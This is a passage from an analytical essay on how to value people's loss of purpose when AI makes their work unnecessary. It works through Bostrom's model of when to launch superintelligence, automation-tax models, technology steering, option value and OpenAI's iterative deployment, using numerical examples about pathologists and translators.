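Very long lives also make it less clear that the loss is transitional. If the people who remember being needed live for 1,400 years, they will feel the loss for that long unless they get over it.

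### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker choose a launch date. Waiting allows researchers to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. If the initial risk is p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r, the expected number of remaining years for a launch at time t is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀·e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is the one at which a little more waiting would cost as much through ordinary deaths as it would gain through safety:

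t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or negative, it is best to launch at once. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and a little over nine years for an initial risk of 50%.

Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. Fast research soon removes most of the danger, while waiting for slow research barely reduces it. The longest waits are justified when the danger is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the danger is extreme and never falls, it is best not to launch at all.

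A fuller version of the model includes quality of life and discounting. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 4.1 years if life afterwards is ten times as good as now. The same formula gives 6.7 years if life is twice as good and 11.3 years if it is equally good. Adding an obsolescence cost lengthens this last wait to 12.5 years at a weight of 0.91, 14.9 years at 0.8 and 28.9 years at 0.6. The wait is longer when people have less to gain from a launch, because they have less reason to accept the higher risk of an early one.

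Bostrom points out that making the future even better has a limited effect on the best launch date, because once life after launch is good enough, the main concern is surviving to enjoy it. But as the weight falls towards 0.56, the best wait grows without limit, until it is best never to launch.

He also takes into account that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Each additional year may be worth less to someone who already has many. Including this in the version with life twice as good lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

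In his most detailed models, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. Researchers would probably learn most about safety soon after the system existed, because they could then test it and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the launch date should depend on the results. The pause could be longer if other medical advances had already cut death rates, and should be shorter if nearly superintelligent systems had made the world more dangerous.

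A pause that developers took for safety could also give people who are about to lose their roles some time to prepare, though none of these pauses is intended for them.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them cannot wait long. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, gives their interests extra weight and so favours launching sooner. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries, though younger on average, can still expect fewer remaining years than people in rich countries, which strengthens the argument.

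The result also depends on how a prioritarian counts lifespan. People might count as worse off if they have few years left, or if their whole lives will be short, however much of them remains. Bostrom finds it less plausible that the young have a stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, but there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has the better claim to it.

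The "full cup" view holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. This would reverse the argument. Older people would have little to gain from a launch, while younger people could lose years that matter a great deal, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

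Obsolescence widens the gap between the risks that older and younger people could accept. Suppose an 85-year-old has five years left, a 30-year-old has fifty, and superintelligence would give each of them twenty more. If life stayed equally good, the older person could accept a risk of up to 80% under Bostrom's formula, and the younger one up to 29%. If quality of life fell to 0.8 of its current level, these limits would fall to 75% and 11%. The older person would still gain a great deal from living longer, but the younger one would spend the fifty years she already expected in a less satisfying world.

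Prioritarians would probably give many obsolescence costs less weight than the patients' gains. A pathologist with an interesting job and a guaranteed salary is better off than someone dying of cancer. The same may not be true of someone who has little apart from work, like the refugees in the Bangladesh trial. And a trucker who never recovers from losing her role could become one of the worst off, even if she was doing well before.

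### If preparation reduces the loss

Bostrom's models don't let waiting reduce the loss from obsolescence, but this effect is simple to add. Suppose launching is perfectly safe, and people could avoid some of the loss by retraining or finding new projects first. If those who survive until the launch will live for 1,400 years, each year of delay still reduces average life expectancy by about 34 years, because some people die before the launch.

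By comparison, a drop of 0.09 in quality of life that lasts twenty years is equivalent to losing less than two years of life. Even if waiting prevented the whole loss, avoiding it would justify a delay of less than three weeks. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, avoiding the loss would justify a delay of nearly three years.

A permanent loss is a better reason to wait, because the benefit of reducing it lasts for the rest of everyone's life. If people lived for 1,400 years, a year of preparation would have to raise life satisfaction afterwards by at least about 0.15 points to be worth the delay. If each year of preparation halved the remaining loss, starting from 0.6 points, the best wait would be about sixteen months. If halving the loss took five years, people should not wait at all. The case for waiting to prepare therefore depends on both the size of the loss and how quickly preparation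 reduces it.

### Systems that save no lives

For a system that does not change anyone's risk of death, m₁ and m₀ are the same and cancel out. The condition becomes:

x < 1 − q₀/q₁

If such a system made life 5% better, the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone would be just under 5%. If it made life worse overall, it would not be worth releasing even if it were completely safe. Only quality of life now affects the result, so centuries of extra life no longer make an obsolescence cost negligible.

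Most such systems pose no threat to human survival, and the Treasury's method suits them better. For example, a translation program might save ten million customers £50 each a year, after the cost of fully compensating 50,000 translators for their lost income. The customers would gain £500 million in total. If each translator lost 0.3 points of life satisfaction, their combined loss would be worth £195 million, and the program should go ahead. The switching value is 0.77 points, slightly above the range from the surveys. If the program saved customers only £20 each, the gain would be £200 million, almost equal to the loss.

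The customers' gain has to be measured in pounds because a saving of £50 is too small to show up in a life-satisfaction survey, and the 2021 UK government guidance warns about small changes like this. An official who counted only WELLBYs would count the translators' loss but miss the customers' gain.

Delay also does much less harm when nobody's life depends on the system. Postponing the translation program for a year would cost customers £500 million. Ignoring discounting, the translators' loss would total £1.95 billion if it lasted ten years. The delay would be worth its cost if a year of preparation reduced that loss by just over a quarter.

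### Criticism of Bostrom's paper, and his replies

Bostrom concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations, for whom human extinction would matter far more than a delay, and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status. His models treat the launch as a single event at a date somebody can choose, although nobody has full control. An actual pause might move development into secret military programmes or become permanent.

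In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom says these limits let Bostrom avoid responsibility for what is in effect an argument for rushing. He objects that Bostrom's paper deals almost entirely with how well people's lives feel to them and neglects what they want. He thinks an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Overriding people's preferences to give them longer lives would, in his view, be paternalism. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

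Haggstrom's objection is also relevant to q₁. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom argued that life could remain meaningful after work had disappeared. Haggstrom suspects most readers would find the lives described there repellent. If he is right, those readers would choose a weight below 1 where Bostrom chooses 2 or 10, though they would be relying on a prediction about a life they have never tried.

Readers made similar points in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One wrote that the calculation leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis.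 He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by improving their minds, and added that most people already don't understand how most technology works.

His answer about understanding is partly convincing, since people can learn from a machine's explanations. But it does not help someone who wants to be needed, because a good explanation of how the machine cures cancer gives a doctor nothing to do. The answer about families also works less well for obsolescence than for survival. Parents may want their children to grow up to be useful to somebody, but children have no obvious corresponding wish for their parents.

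The same reader objected that the surgery comparison lets a planner decide and ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision, but that analysing the options first still helps. He also said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that it was the view he would endorse all things considered. He saw it as one possible part of a more complicated moral position.

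Another commenter pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom responded to criticism of this kind by saying that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That may be true of politics, but it does not show that the view is right.

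### Where the method breaks down

The weights depend on who is asked. A pathologist in 2026 might give a world without necessary work a weight of 0.7, while her granddaughter, who grew up in that world, might give it 1.1. If life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 5% with the pathologist's weight and 39% with her granddaughter's. More surveys would not settle which of them is right, because the two women may be judging life by different standards.

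The weight also depends on which life satisfaction score is treated as equivalent to being dead. A fall from 7 to 6.4 gives a weight of 0.91 if that score is 0, but 0.88 if it is 2. The Treasury's method also assumes that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone.

Without discounting, the assumed 1,400-year lifespan outweighs every other factor. The formula allows a 71% risk of killing everyone now alive for the sake of a very long life that is only a tenth as good as today's, a gamble hardly anybody would take. If additional years become less valuable at the rate Bostrom uses elsewhere, the figure falls only to about 60%. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would make such long lives possible and that other medicine would not. If doctors could stop ageing without superintelligence, m₀ would fall to the level of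 m₁, and the decision would again depend on whether life afterwards was better.

Some losses are not experiences. One could lower q₁ to reflect Lederman's view of service, but no survey could determine by how much. The end of a centuries-old craft may not reduce anyone's well-being, so on Cohen's view something of value could disappear without changing q₁.

The UK government partly addresses effects that officials cannot price by telling them to draw up two versions of a proposal, one with the desirable feature and one without, and to show decision-makers the difference in cost. A health minister could compare an AI system that only checks pathologists' reports with one that replaces the pathologists. If both found the same number of cancers but the checking system cost £30 million more a year, keeping 2,000 pathologists in their role would cost £15,000 each a year. The measured loss of life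 satisfaction could justify at most £7,800 of that, so the minister would have to decide whether being needed was worth the other £7,200.

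## Slowing deployment so that people can adjust

The health minister could also bring in the replacement system gradually. If hospitals switched over twenty years instead of one, many pathologists would retire before a machine replaced them, and fewer students would start training. Patients would eventually get the same system. Economists have studied when gradual change is better than sudden change, mostly in the case of workers who lose income. They reason that the benefits of a new machine are permanent, while much of the harm depends on how quickly it arrives.

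### A temporary tax on machines

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the economy as a set of islands, each representing one kind of job. On some islands, a machine arrives that can do the workers' job, and it gets cheaper every year. If it does a clerk's daily work for $100, no employer will pay the clerk $120, so her wage falls as the machine gets cheaper. Wages on the other islands rise. Clerks can move there, but only slowly, because they have to find jobs and learn new skills. In the long run, everyone earns more than before.

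A 10% tax on the machine would raise its cost to $110, and the clerk's wage would rise with it. The government would share the revenue equally among all households. A small tax makes the economy only a little less productive, because it discourages only those uses of the machine that were barely worth their cost, and it raises the pay of every clerk who is still stuck. So some tax is better than none while many people have yet to move.

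The best tax rate changes from year to year. The full formula adds up the effects on every group of workers, but the part for one disrupted occupation is:

tax rate = (workers' total pay ÷ spending on machines) × (extra value of a dollar to these workers) × (percentage fall in their wage when firms use 1% more machines)

Suppose firms spend as much on the clerks as on the machines, a dollar is worth 30% more to a clerk than to the average person, and 1% more machines lowers clerks' wages by 0.3%. The tax should then be 1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The rate falls to 1.8% if many clerks later leave and firms spend five times as much on machines as on the remaining clerks, and to zero once every clerk has moved.

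Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to routine office, sales, factory and transport jobs in the United States from 1985. Workers left the disrupted jobs at a rate of 2.7% a year, so half of them would have moved after about 26 years. The income of people who started in these jobs fell by 12% by 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The best tax was 7.5% to 10% for the first decade (up to 16% in some versions of the model) and then declined. Without a tax, the disrupted workers were 1% to 3% worse off and everyone else was about 8% better off. The tax improved the disrupted workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduced everyone else's gain by 1 to 2.

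When workers can save, the best policy is to keep the machines out completely for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this is equivalent to announcing a technology and committing to deploy it later.

They do not conclude that inventors should work more slowly. If the technology had advanced at half the speed, people would have been 0.42% worse off, even without any tax. Slower progress protects the clerks' wages as a tax does, but it raises no revenue and gives up more output. With the best tax in place, faster progress always makes people better off, because a government that wants to delay a machine's use can tax it. This supports building quickly and deploying slowly. Withholding a pathology system would resemble slower progress, whereas charging a very high price for it at first would resemble the tax, except that the laboratory would keep the revenue.

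The argument for a tax disappears if the government can compensate exactly the people who lose, but governments usually find it hard to identify them. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that trade with China cost workers. The pathologists on full pay are already compensated in this way, so Lehr and Restrepo's model gives no reason to delay for their sake.

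### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality. Suppose a machine reduces a clerk's income from $50,000 to $30,000, and she expects to earn $45,000 again after five years of searching and retraining. She has few savings, and banks rarely lend to people between jobs, so a dollar this year is worth much more to her than a dollar in five years. The firm that buys the machine weighs present costs against future profits at the market interest rate and ignores how short of money she is now. If the firm automated more slowly, she would have more income in the years when she most needs it.

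In theory, a tax on automation combined with help for people changing jobs could make displaced workers better off and leave everyone else no worse off. Beraja and Zorzi's numerical model of the United States since 1980 includes the tax but not the help, and some people end up worse off. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16.

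| Group | Effect of the tax, as a change in consumption |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

For someone who spends £30,000 a year, 0.20% is £60. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), reported a gain of 4%, twenty times as much, so the result evidently depends heavily on the model's design. The gain is larger if wages in automated jobs fall behind faster than they did after 1980, as they might with AI. Giving the displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost an average of $19,116 each, or about $1.1 trillion in total.

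*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason for a tax: workers are also customers. When one of ten equal competitors lays people off, those people buy less from all ten, so the firm that laid them off bears only a tenth of the lost sales. The proposed tax would charge it for the other nine-tenths.

Neither argument applies to the pathologists on full pay. They don't need to borrow, and they can keep spending as before.

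### Favouring technology that needs people

A government can also try to influence which machines firms develop. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, the economist Anton Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with intelligent assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. He suggests that governments lower taxes on labour, tax machines that only replace people, and assess the effects on workers before funding AI research.

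Favouring AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them lowers output if the replacements would produce more. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) concludes that this loss is more worth accepting where the social safety net is less efficient. Suppose a system that replaces pathologists would make the country £20 million a year richer than one that assists them, but 2,000 pathologists would have to take jobs paying £25,000 a year less. Compensating them would take £50 million a year. If the government could transfer that money at no extra cost, it should choose the replacement and compensate the pathologists. But collecting taxes and running benefit schemes uses up resources. If this adds 20p to each pound of compensation, the waste is £10 million a year and the replacement is still better. If it adds 50p, the waste is £25 million, which exceeds the £20 million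 gain, so the assistant is better.

As machines reduce the value of labour, the benefit of steering technology to raise wages at first grows and then shrinks. Suppose steering raises wages by 10%. A worker on $40,000 gains $4,000. If her wage had already fallen to $20,000, she would gain only $2,000, but each dollar might be worth four times as much to her, so steering would do twice as much good. If her wage fell to $2,000 and she lived mainly on benefits, she would gain just $200, and it would be better to improve the benefits. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore expect policy to shift towards redistribution, and the remaining steering to focus more on human well-being than on workers' productivity.

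### Adding the loss that money does not replace

*What is Work For?* (2026) argues from a survey of workers that work has value apart from money across income groups and occupations. If so, supplementing incomes may not be enough after a large shock from AI. An obsolescence cost would enter each of the three models in a different place.

Lehr and Restrepo's formula represents workers' hardship as the extra value of a dollar to them. An obsolescence cost needs a separate term, such as the number of people who lose their roles each year multiplied by the loss to each, because a pathologist who misses her work does not necessarily get more out of an additional dollar. Adding this term would make no difference in the basic version of the model, where 2.7% of workers move each year regardless of the tax. The tax raises workers' wages while they wait to move but does not keep anyone in a job for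 longer.

Counting the cost of obsolescence also weakens the proof that faster progress never does harm, because the proof relies on a government being able to undo a machine's effects by taxing it. A tax could keep the pathologists at work, but they still wouldn't be needed while the machine existed.

The obsolescence cost fits more easily into Beraja and Zorzi's model. In that model, people who change occupation usually spend some months unemployed and become 18% less productive, and this cost could be added as a further loss at the same point. Slower automation would also reduce this loss, because fewer people would change jobs in the early years.

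The model in Korinek and Stiglitz's 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress* can already include an obsolescence cost. In one extension, technology affects people's well-being directly as well as through their wages, and the best tax on a technology has a separate part for each effect. In the pathology example, with compensation costing an extra 20p in the pound, a loss of 0.3 points of life satisfaction would add £7.8 million a year to the cost of replacing the pathologists, at the Treasury's price. This would bring the total to £17.8 million, still less than the £20 million gain. A loss of 0.6 points would bring it to £25.6 million, making the assistant the better choice. The part of the tax based on wages shrinks as labour loses its value, but the part based on well-being does not, so an obsolescence cost could remain a reason to steer technology after the economic reason had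 gone.

None of these calculations allows for crowding. A translator who loses her job in a year when few others do can find a place on a course and an employer with a vacancy, and most of her friends will still be working. If every translator lost their job in the same year, they would all compete for the same courses and vacancies. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a paper on the speed of AI adoption and people's limited capacity to adjust, cites a 1969 economics paper on using tolls to keep queues short. The comparison is a good one because each person who joins a queue makes everyone behind them wait longer.

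The translation program from the Treasury calculation can show how much this might matter. It saves customers £500 million a year, and the 50,000 translators lose £195 million a year between them until they find new roles. Suppose that takes two years, plus a further 20 years multiplied by the share of translators displaced annually. If the developer releases the program in equal yearly steps, starting at once, the costs are:

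| Years to full release | Share displaced each year | Years for each translator to recover | Translators' loss | Savings customers forgo | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22 | £4,290 million | £0 | £4,290 million |
| 2 | 50% | 12 | £2,340 million | £250 million | £2,590 million |
| 4 | 25% | 7 | £1,365 million | £750 million | £2,115 million |
| 10 | 10% | 4 | £780 million | £2,250 million | £3,030 million |
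| 20 | 5% | 3 | £585 million | £4,750 million | £5,335 million |

Spreading the program's release over four years is best. Releasing it all at once costs about twice as much, and spreading it over 20 years is even worse. This result depends on the crowding effect, which is set at 20 years, an invented figure. If that figure were five years, the best release period would be two years, and without any crowding, immediate release would be best.

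The same calculation supports a two-year release for the pathology system, given 2,000 pathologists and 1,000 extra years of life for patients annually. That result is disturbing because patients would lose 500 years of life. Anyone who thinks it wrong to let patients die for their doctors' sake will reject it. But a hospital can avoid the choice by using the system at once as a second reader and replacing the pathologists later. Patients would benefit immediately, and the hospital would pay for the delay in salaries.

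### An economy with nowhere else to go

All these arguments for delay assume that displaced people can move to other work. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, displaced clerks take jobs that machines don't do, and in Beraja and Zorzi's, machines never enter a little under half of the occupations. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites earlier research in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire, because new workers choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. That result also assumes that there are still occupations for them to choose.

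Pascual Restrepo, who co-wrote *Optimal Gradualism*, also describes an economy without a safe island in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). The paper assumes that people have learned how to make computers do all economically valuable work, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and advancing science, while supplementary work includes the arts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans.

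Wages would not fall to zero, because computing power would still be scarce and a person who did a task would free some of it for other uses. But nobody could earn more than it would cost to do their work by computer. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If wages were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to.

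Labour's share of all income would still approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would contribute at most 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of the total. He notes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

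Displaced people might move into supplementary work. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo believes most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. He thinks some of these jobs could remain familiar and meaningful, and he may be right, since a cook could matter to her customers even if her work added nothing to economic growth. But in his model, people keep this work only because so many of them are available to do it, which keeps wages too low for automation to be worthwhile. If the cook left, the restaurant could replace her cheaply, so her customers would not depend on her as a patient once depended on a pathologist.

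The zone without AGI is no better as a place to end up. People there would need one another again, but only because they had agreed not to use the machines, like Suits's utopians.

Restrepo also shows that the speed of the change depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate one task after another and workers move gradually to the tasks that remain. If computing power is plentiful and firms lack only a method for automating a task, each new method displaces people suddenly. A developer or government could make a sudden change more gradual by slowing deployment. In either case, workers eventually reach the last task that uses their skill and have no other task to move to once machines can do it.

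If the translators could never find another role, the table would no longer apply, because preparation could not reduce their loss and the only choice would be whether to release the program. Each year of delay would spare them a loss of £195 million but cost customers £500 million, so delay would never be worthwhile. If the translators' yearly loss were larger than the customers' yearly savings, it would be better not to release the program at all.

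### What delay could still achieve

Even if no new occupations appear, a delay could let current workers finish their careers. Suppose translators' careers last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, so the average translator has 20 years left. If the program replaced them all at once and none recovered before retirement, they would lose £3.9 billion. If it replaced them only as they retired, no translator would lose a role, but customers would forgo £9.75 billion. The delay would break even if the program saved customers only £200 million a year. Waiting for people to retire is therefore an expensive way to protect them, and makes sense mainly for systems with modest benefits.

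A pause would also do nothing for the next generation unless they grew up with different expectations. Schools now prepare children largely for jobs, but they could spend more time on music, sport, crafts and organising clubs. Norms could also change until being out of work felt as acceptable as retirement does now. But two years in the camps had not changed the Rohingya men's expectations, so a pause of a year or two would probably be too short.

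A society could also decide whose work should disappear first. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, a planner who wants to maximise total well-being phases out work gradually as machines produce more, beginning with people who are less productive and dislike their jobs. Others could keep working for the structure and purpose it gives them, and pathologists who love their work would be among the last to stop. In his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek likewise sees steering as a way to "buy time" for building institutions that share out the income from machines. Those institutions would address the loss of income, but the loss of purpose would need separate planning.

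People prepare during a delay only if they believe it will end when the government says it will. Lehr and Restrepo give the example of Colombia, which planned in 1990 to open its markets to foreign goods gradually. The government feared that people would doubt its commitment and that opponents would block the reform, so it cut effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years later. Cuts that fast would have been justified if workers had left the protected industries at a rate of 20% a year, but they left at about 3%.

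A credible deployment date would matter most to people who have not yet chosen a career. A twenty-year delay would let every pathologist over 45 reach retirement age, but if medical schools kept training as many new pathologists as before, there would be just as many to displace when the delay ended.

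## Waiting when the loss may be permanent and cannot be judged in advance

A delay can be worthwhile even if it does not help anyone adjust, because a society may learn in the meantime how well its members are likely to cope. That knowledge matters most if the society could not go back after making human effort unnecessary. Economists can calculate its value as long as people agree on what coping would mean.

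### The value of finding out first

The calculation comes from disputes about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will later value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that waits can still fell a forest later, but it cannot quickly restore one it has felled. This is a reason to wait, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

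Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a system that would make most human work unnecessary. If society adapts, the result will be worth +10. If it does not, the result will be worth −12, and nobody will be able to undo it. The government thinks society has a 60% chance of adapting, so building now is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = +1.2

An official who looked only at this average would build. But suppose the government could wait for one period, at a cost of 1, and would know by the end of it whether society would adapt. It would then build only in the good case, so waiting is worth:

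0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = +5

Waiting is better by 3.8, although neither the system nor the odds have changed. By waiting, the government gives up 1 but avoids a 40% chance of losing 12, which is an average loss of 4.8. The 4.8 is the option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, missed option value by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

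An option value is never negative, but waiting can still be a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make this point in *Quasi-Option Value* against a critic who had confused the option value with the overall gain from waiting. If waiting cost 5 instead of 1, the government should build at once, despite a 40% chance of permanent loss.

The argument also fails if the loss is easy to undo. If the government could withdraw the system after losing only 2, building now would be worth 5.2, slightly more than waiting. And the argument depends on people learning something by waiting. If the government's research gave the right answer 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 2.8. At about 65%, waiting would be no better than building immediately.

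Even perfect information has no value if the government would make the same decision whatever it learned. If it waited two years to study how pathologists would cope without their work, patients would lose 2,000 years of life, and no plausible finding would change the decision. Those patients' deaths would also be irreversible, as in Bostrom's timing model, so irreversibility does not always favour waiting.

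### Which losses are hard to undo

Switching off a hospital's pathology machine helps only if somebody can still read the slides, so obsolescence may be harder to reverse than it looks.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how organisations might lose that ability without noticing. AI produces work that looks as good as an expert's, and managers conclude that they have replaced the expertise. They hire fewer people and depend more on outside AI suppliers. The remaining experts spend more time checking, unwritten knowledge disappears as people leave, and fewer beginners get any practice. If enough firms do this, the whole economy offers fewer ways into skilled work and recovers less easily when something breaks.

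Beginners in many professions learn by doing simple tasks under supervision, and those are often the first tasks AI can do. A firm that keeps its senior staff but stops hiring juniors may see no harm for years, because the seniors can still do the work. Rohde compares this with COBOL, an old programming language. American government agencies still run essential systems written in it, and a shortage of people who know it makes replacing those systems riskier and more expensive.

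The comparison supports only a moderate conclusion. COBOL programmers are scarce and expensive, but people can still learn the language, and Rohde describes lost skills as "difficult to restore", not impossible. The paper reviews existing findings and contains no new data. Some of those findings are out of date, including a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up research considerably.

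Rohde is also concerned mainly with firms and societies that still need the experts they are losing. Losing them is a harm but not an obsolescence cost. It matters here because a society that regretted giving up necessary work would need their skills to resume it.

If a country stopped training pathologists today, it would still have plenty of teachers in fifteen years, but nearly all of them would have retired in thirty-five. Anyone who wanted to revive the profession then would have to learn from books, recordings and the machines, and the first new pathologists would qualify fifteen years later. The machines might teach extremely well, so the skill might still be recoverable, but going back would become slower and more expensive every year.

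Other losses are permanent from the start. A pathologist who loses her role at 55 cannot get those working years back at 70. Banning the machines later would not let people be the first to discover what the machines had already found, or fully restore their sense of being needed.

### Learning that comes only from release

The main objection to waiting is that people might learn very little from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that some harms, including the replacement of workers, are hard to assess until AI is in real use. How workers feel after being replaced must be at least as hard to assess.

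Economists reach different conclusions about waiting depending on how they think people learn about a technology's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the dangers become clearer over time even if few people use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. An industry should adopt the technology once a year's gain exceeds the expected cost of being unable to switch back after a disaster. Suppose an industry would gain £1 billion a year, and a disaster would carry a 50% chance of leaving it unable to switch back, at a cost of £150 billion. If the chance of a disaster this year is 2%, the expected cost is £1.5 billion and the industry should wait. Once the chance falls to 1%, the expected cost is £750 million and it should go ahead. Private firms would go ahead too soon, because they bear only part of the damage.

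Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using the technology, and discover it sooner if more people use it. He compares the best rate of release under this assumption with the best rate if nobody could learn about the harm. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average.

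| How people learn about the harm | If they can undo the release | If the release is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| By using the system | Release faster | Optimists should release more slowly, and pessimists may release a little |
| By research, or as time passes | No change | Optimists should release more slowly, and pessimists should change nothing |

The government's decision illustrates the top row. Suppose half of the gains and losses arrive in each of two periods, and the government can learn whether society will adapt only by using the system. If it can withdraw the system after the first period, releasing it everywhere is worth 3.6, because failure causes a loss of 6 instead of 12. This trial release would be worthwhile even if the chance of failure were 60%.

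If the government cannot withdraw the system, a partial release is best. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the country using the system. If the harm appears, that share must keep the system and everyone else avoids it. If no harm appears, the government releases it everywhere. On these assumptions, starting with about 63% of the country is worth 1.5, compared with 1.2 for releasing it everywhere at once. A government that thought failure as likely as success would reject a full release, but it could just about justify starting with 40%.

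Being able to withdraw the system therefore adds about 2 to its value in this example. A government could reasonably spend some of that on keeping withdrawal possible, for instance by paying a few hospitals to continue training pathologists to read slides unaided.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for going ahead is stronger when only development provides the information. But they ask whether development really is the only way to get it, and how much development is needed. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, though a few exploratory wells may be enough. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest.

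Some research on obsolescence, like the study of plants, can be done while waiting. Studies compared work with cash in the Bangladesh camps and followed unemployed Germans into retirement without anyone having to build a superintelligence. But nobody knows how people would live if they weren't needed at all, and there is no obvious way to test this on a small scale, as an exploratory well does for drilling. Even replacing every pathologist in a country would reveal little about the effects of replacing everyone.

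Gans also treats an absence of bad news as good news. That is reasonable for faults that appear quickly. But if a profession stops training beginners, the shortage of experts may not appear for twenty years, so an absence of bad news before then is much less reassuring.

### Releasing in steps

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases increasingly capable systems one after another so that it and everyone else can learn from each and adapt before the next. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) traces the policy to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 because it feared the effects on society, a fear Altman now considers misplaced.

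OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a change in the company's view of AI progress. OpenAI once expected AI to go from solving toy problems to transforming the world in a single jump, and thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now expects a continuous series of improvements and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

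The policy is meant to prevent accidents and to help people decide what they value. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI hoped that gradual release would let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". *How we think about safety and alignment* includes shifts in "dominant values and societal norms" among the possible harms of AI, and Altman expects periods when serious societal problems will have to be solved before the company goes further. But neither he nor OpenAI's account of its safety policy specifies how much loss of purpose would be a reason to stop, or who would measure it.

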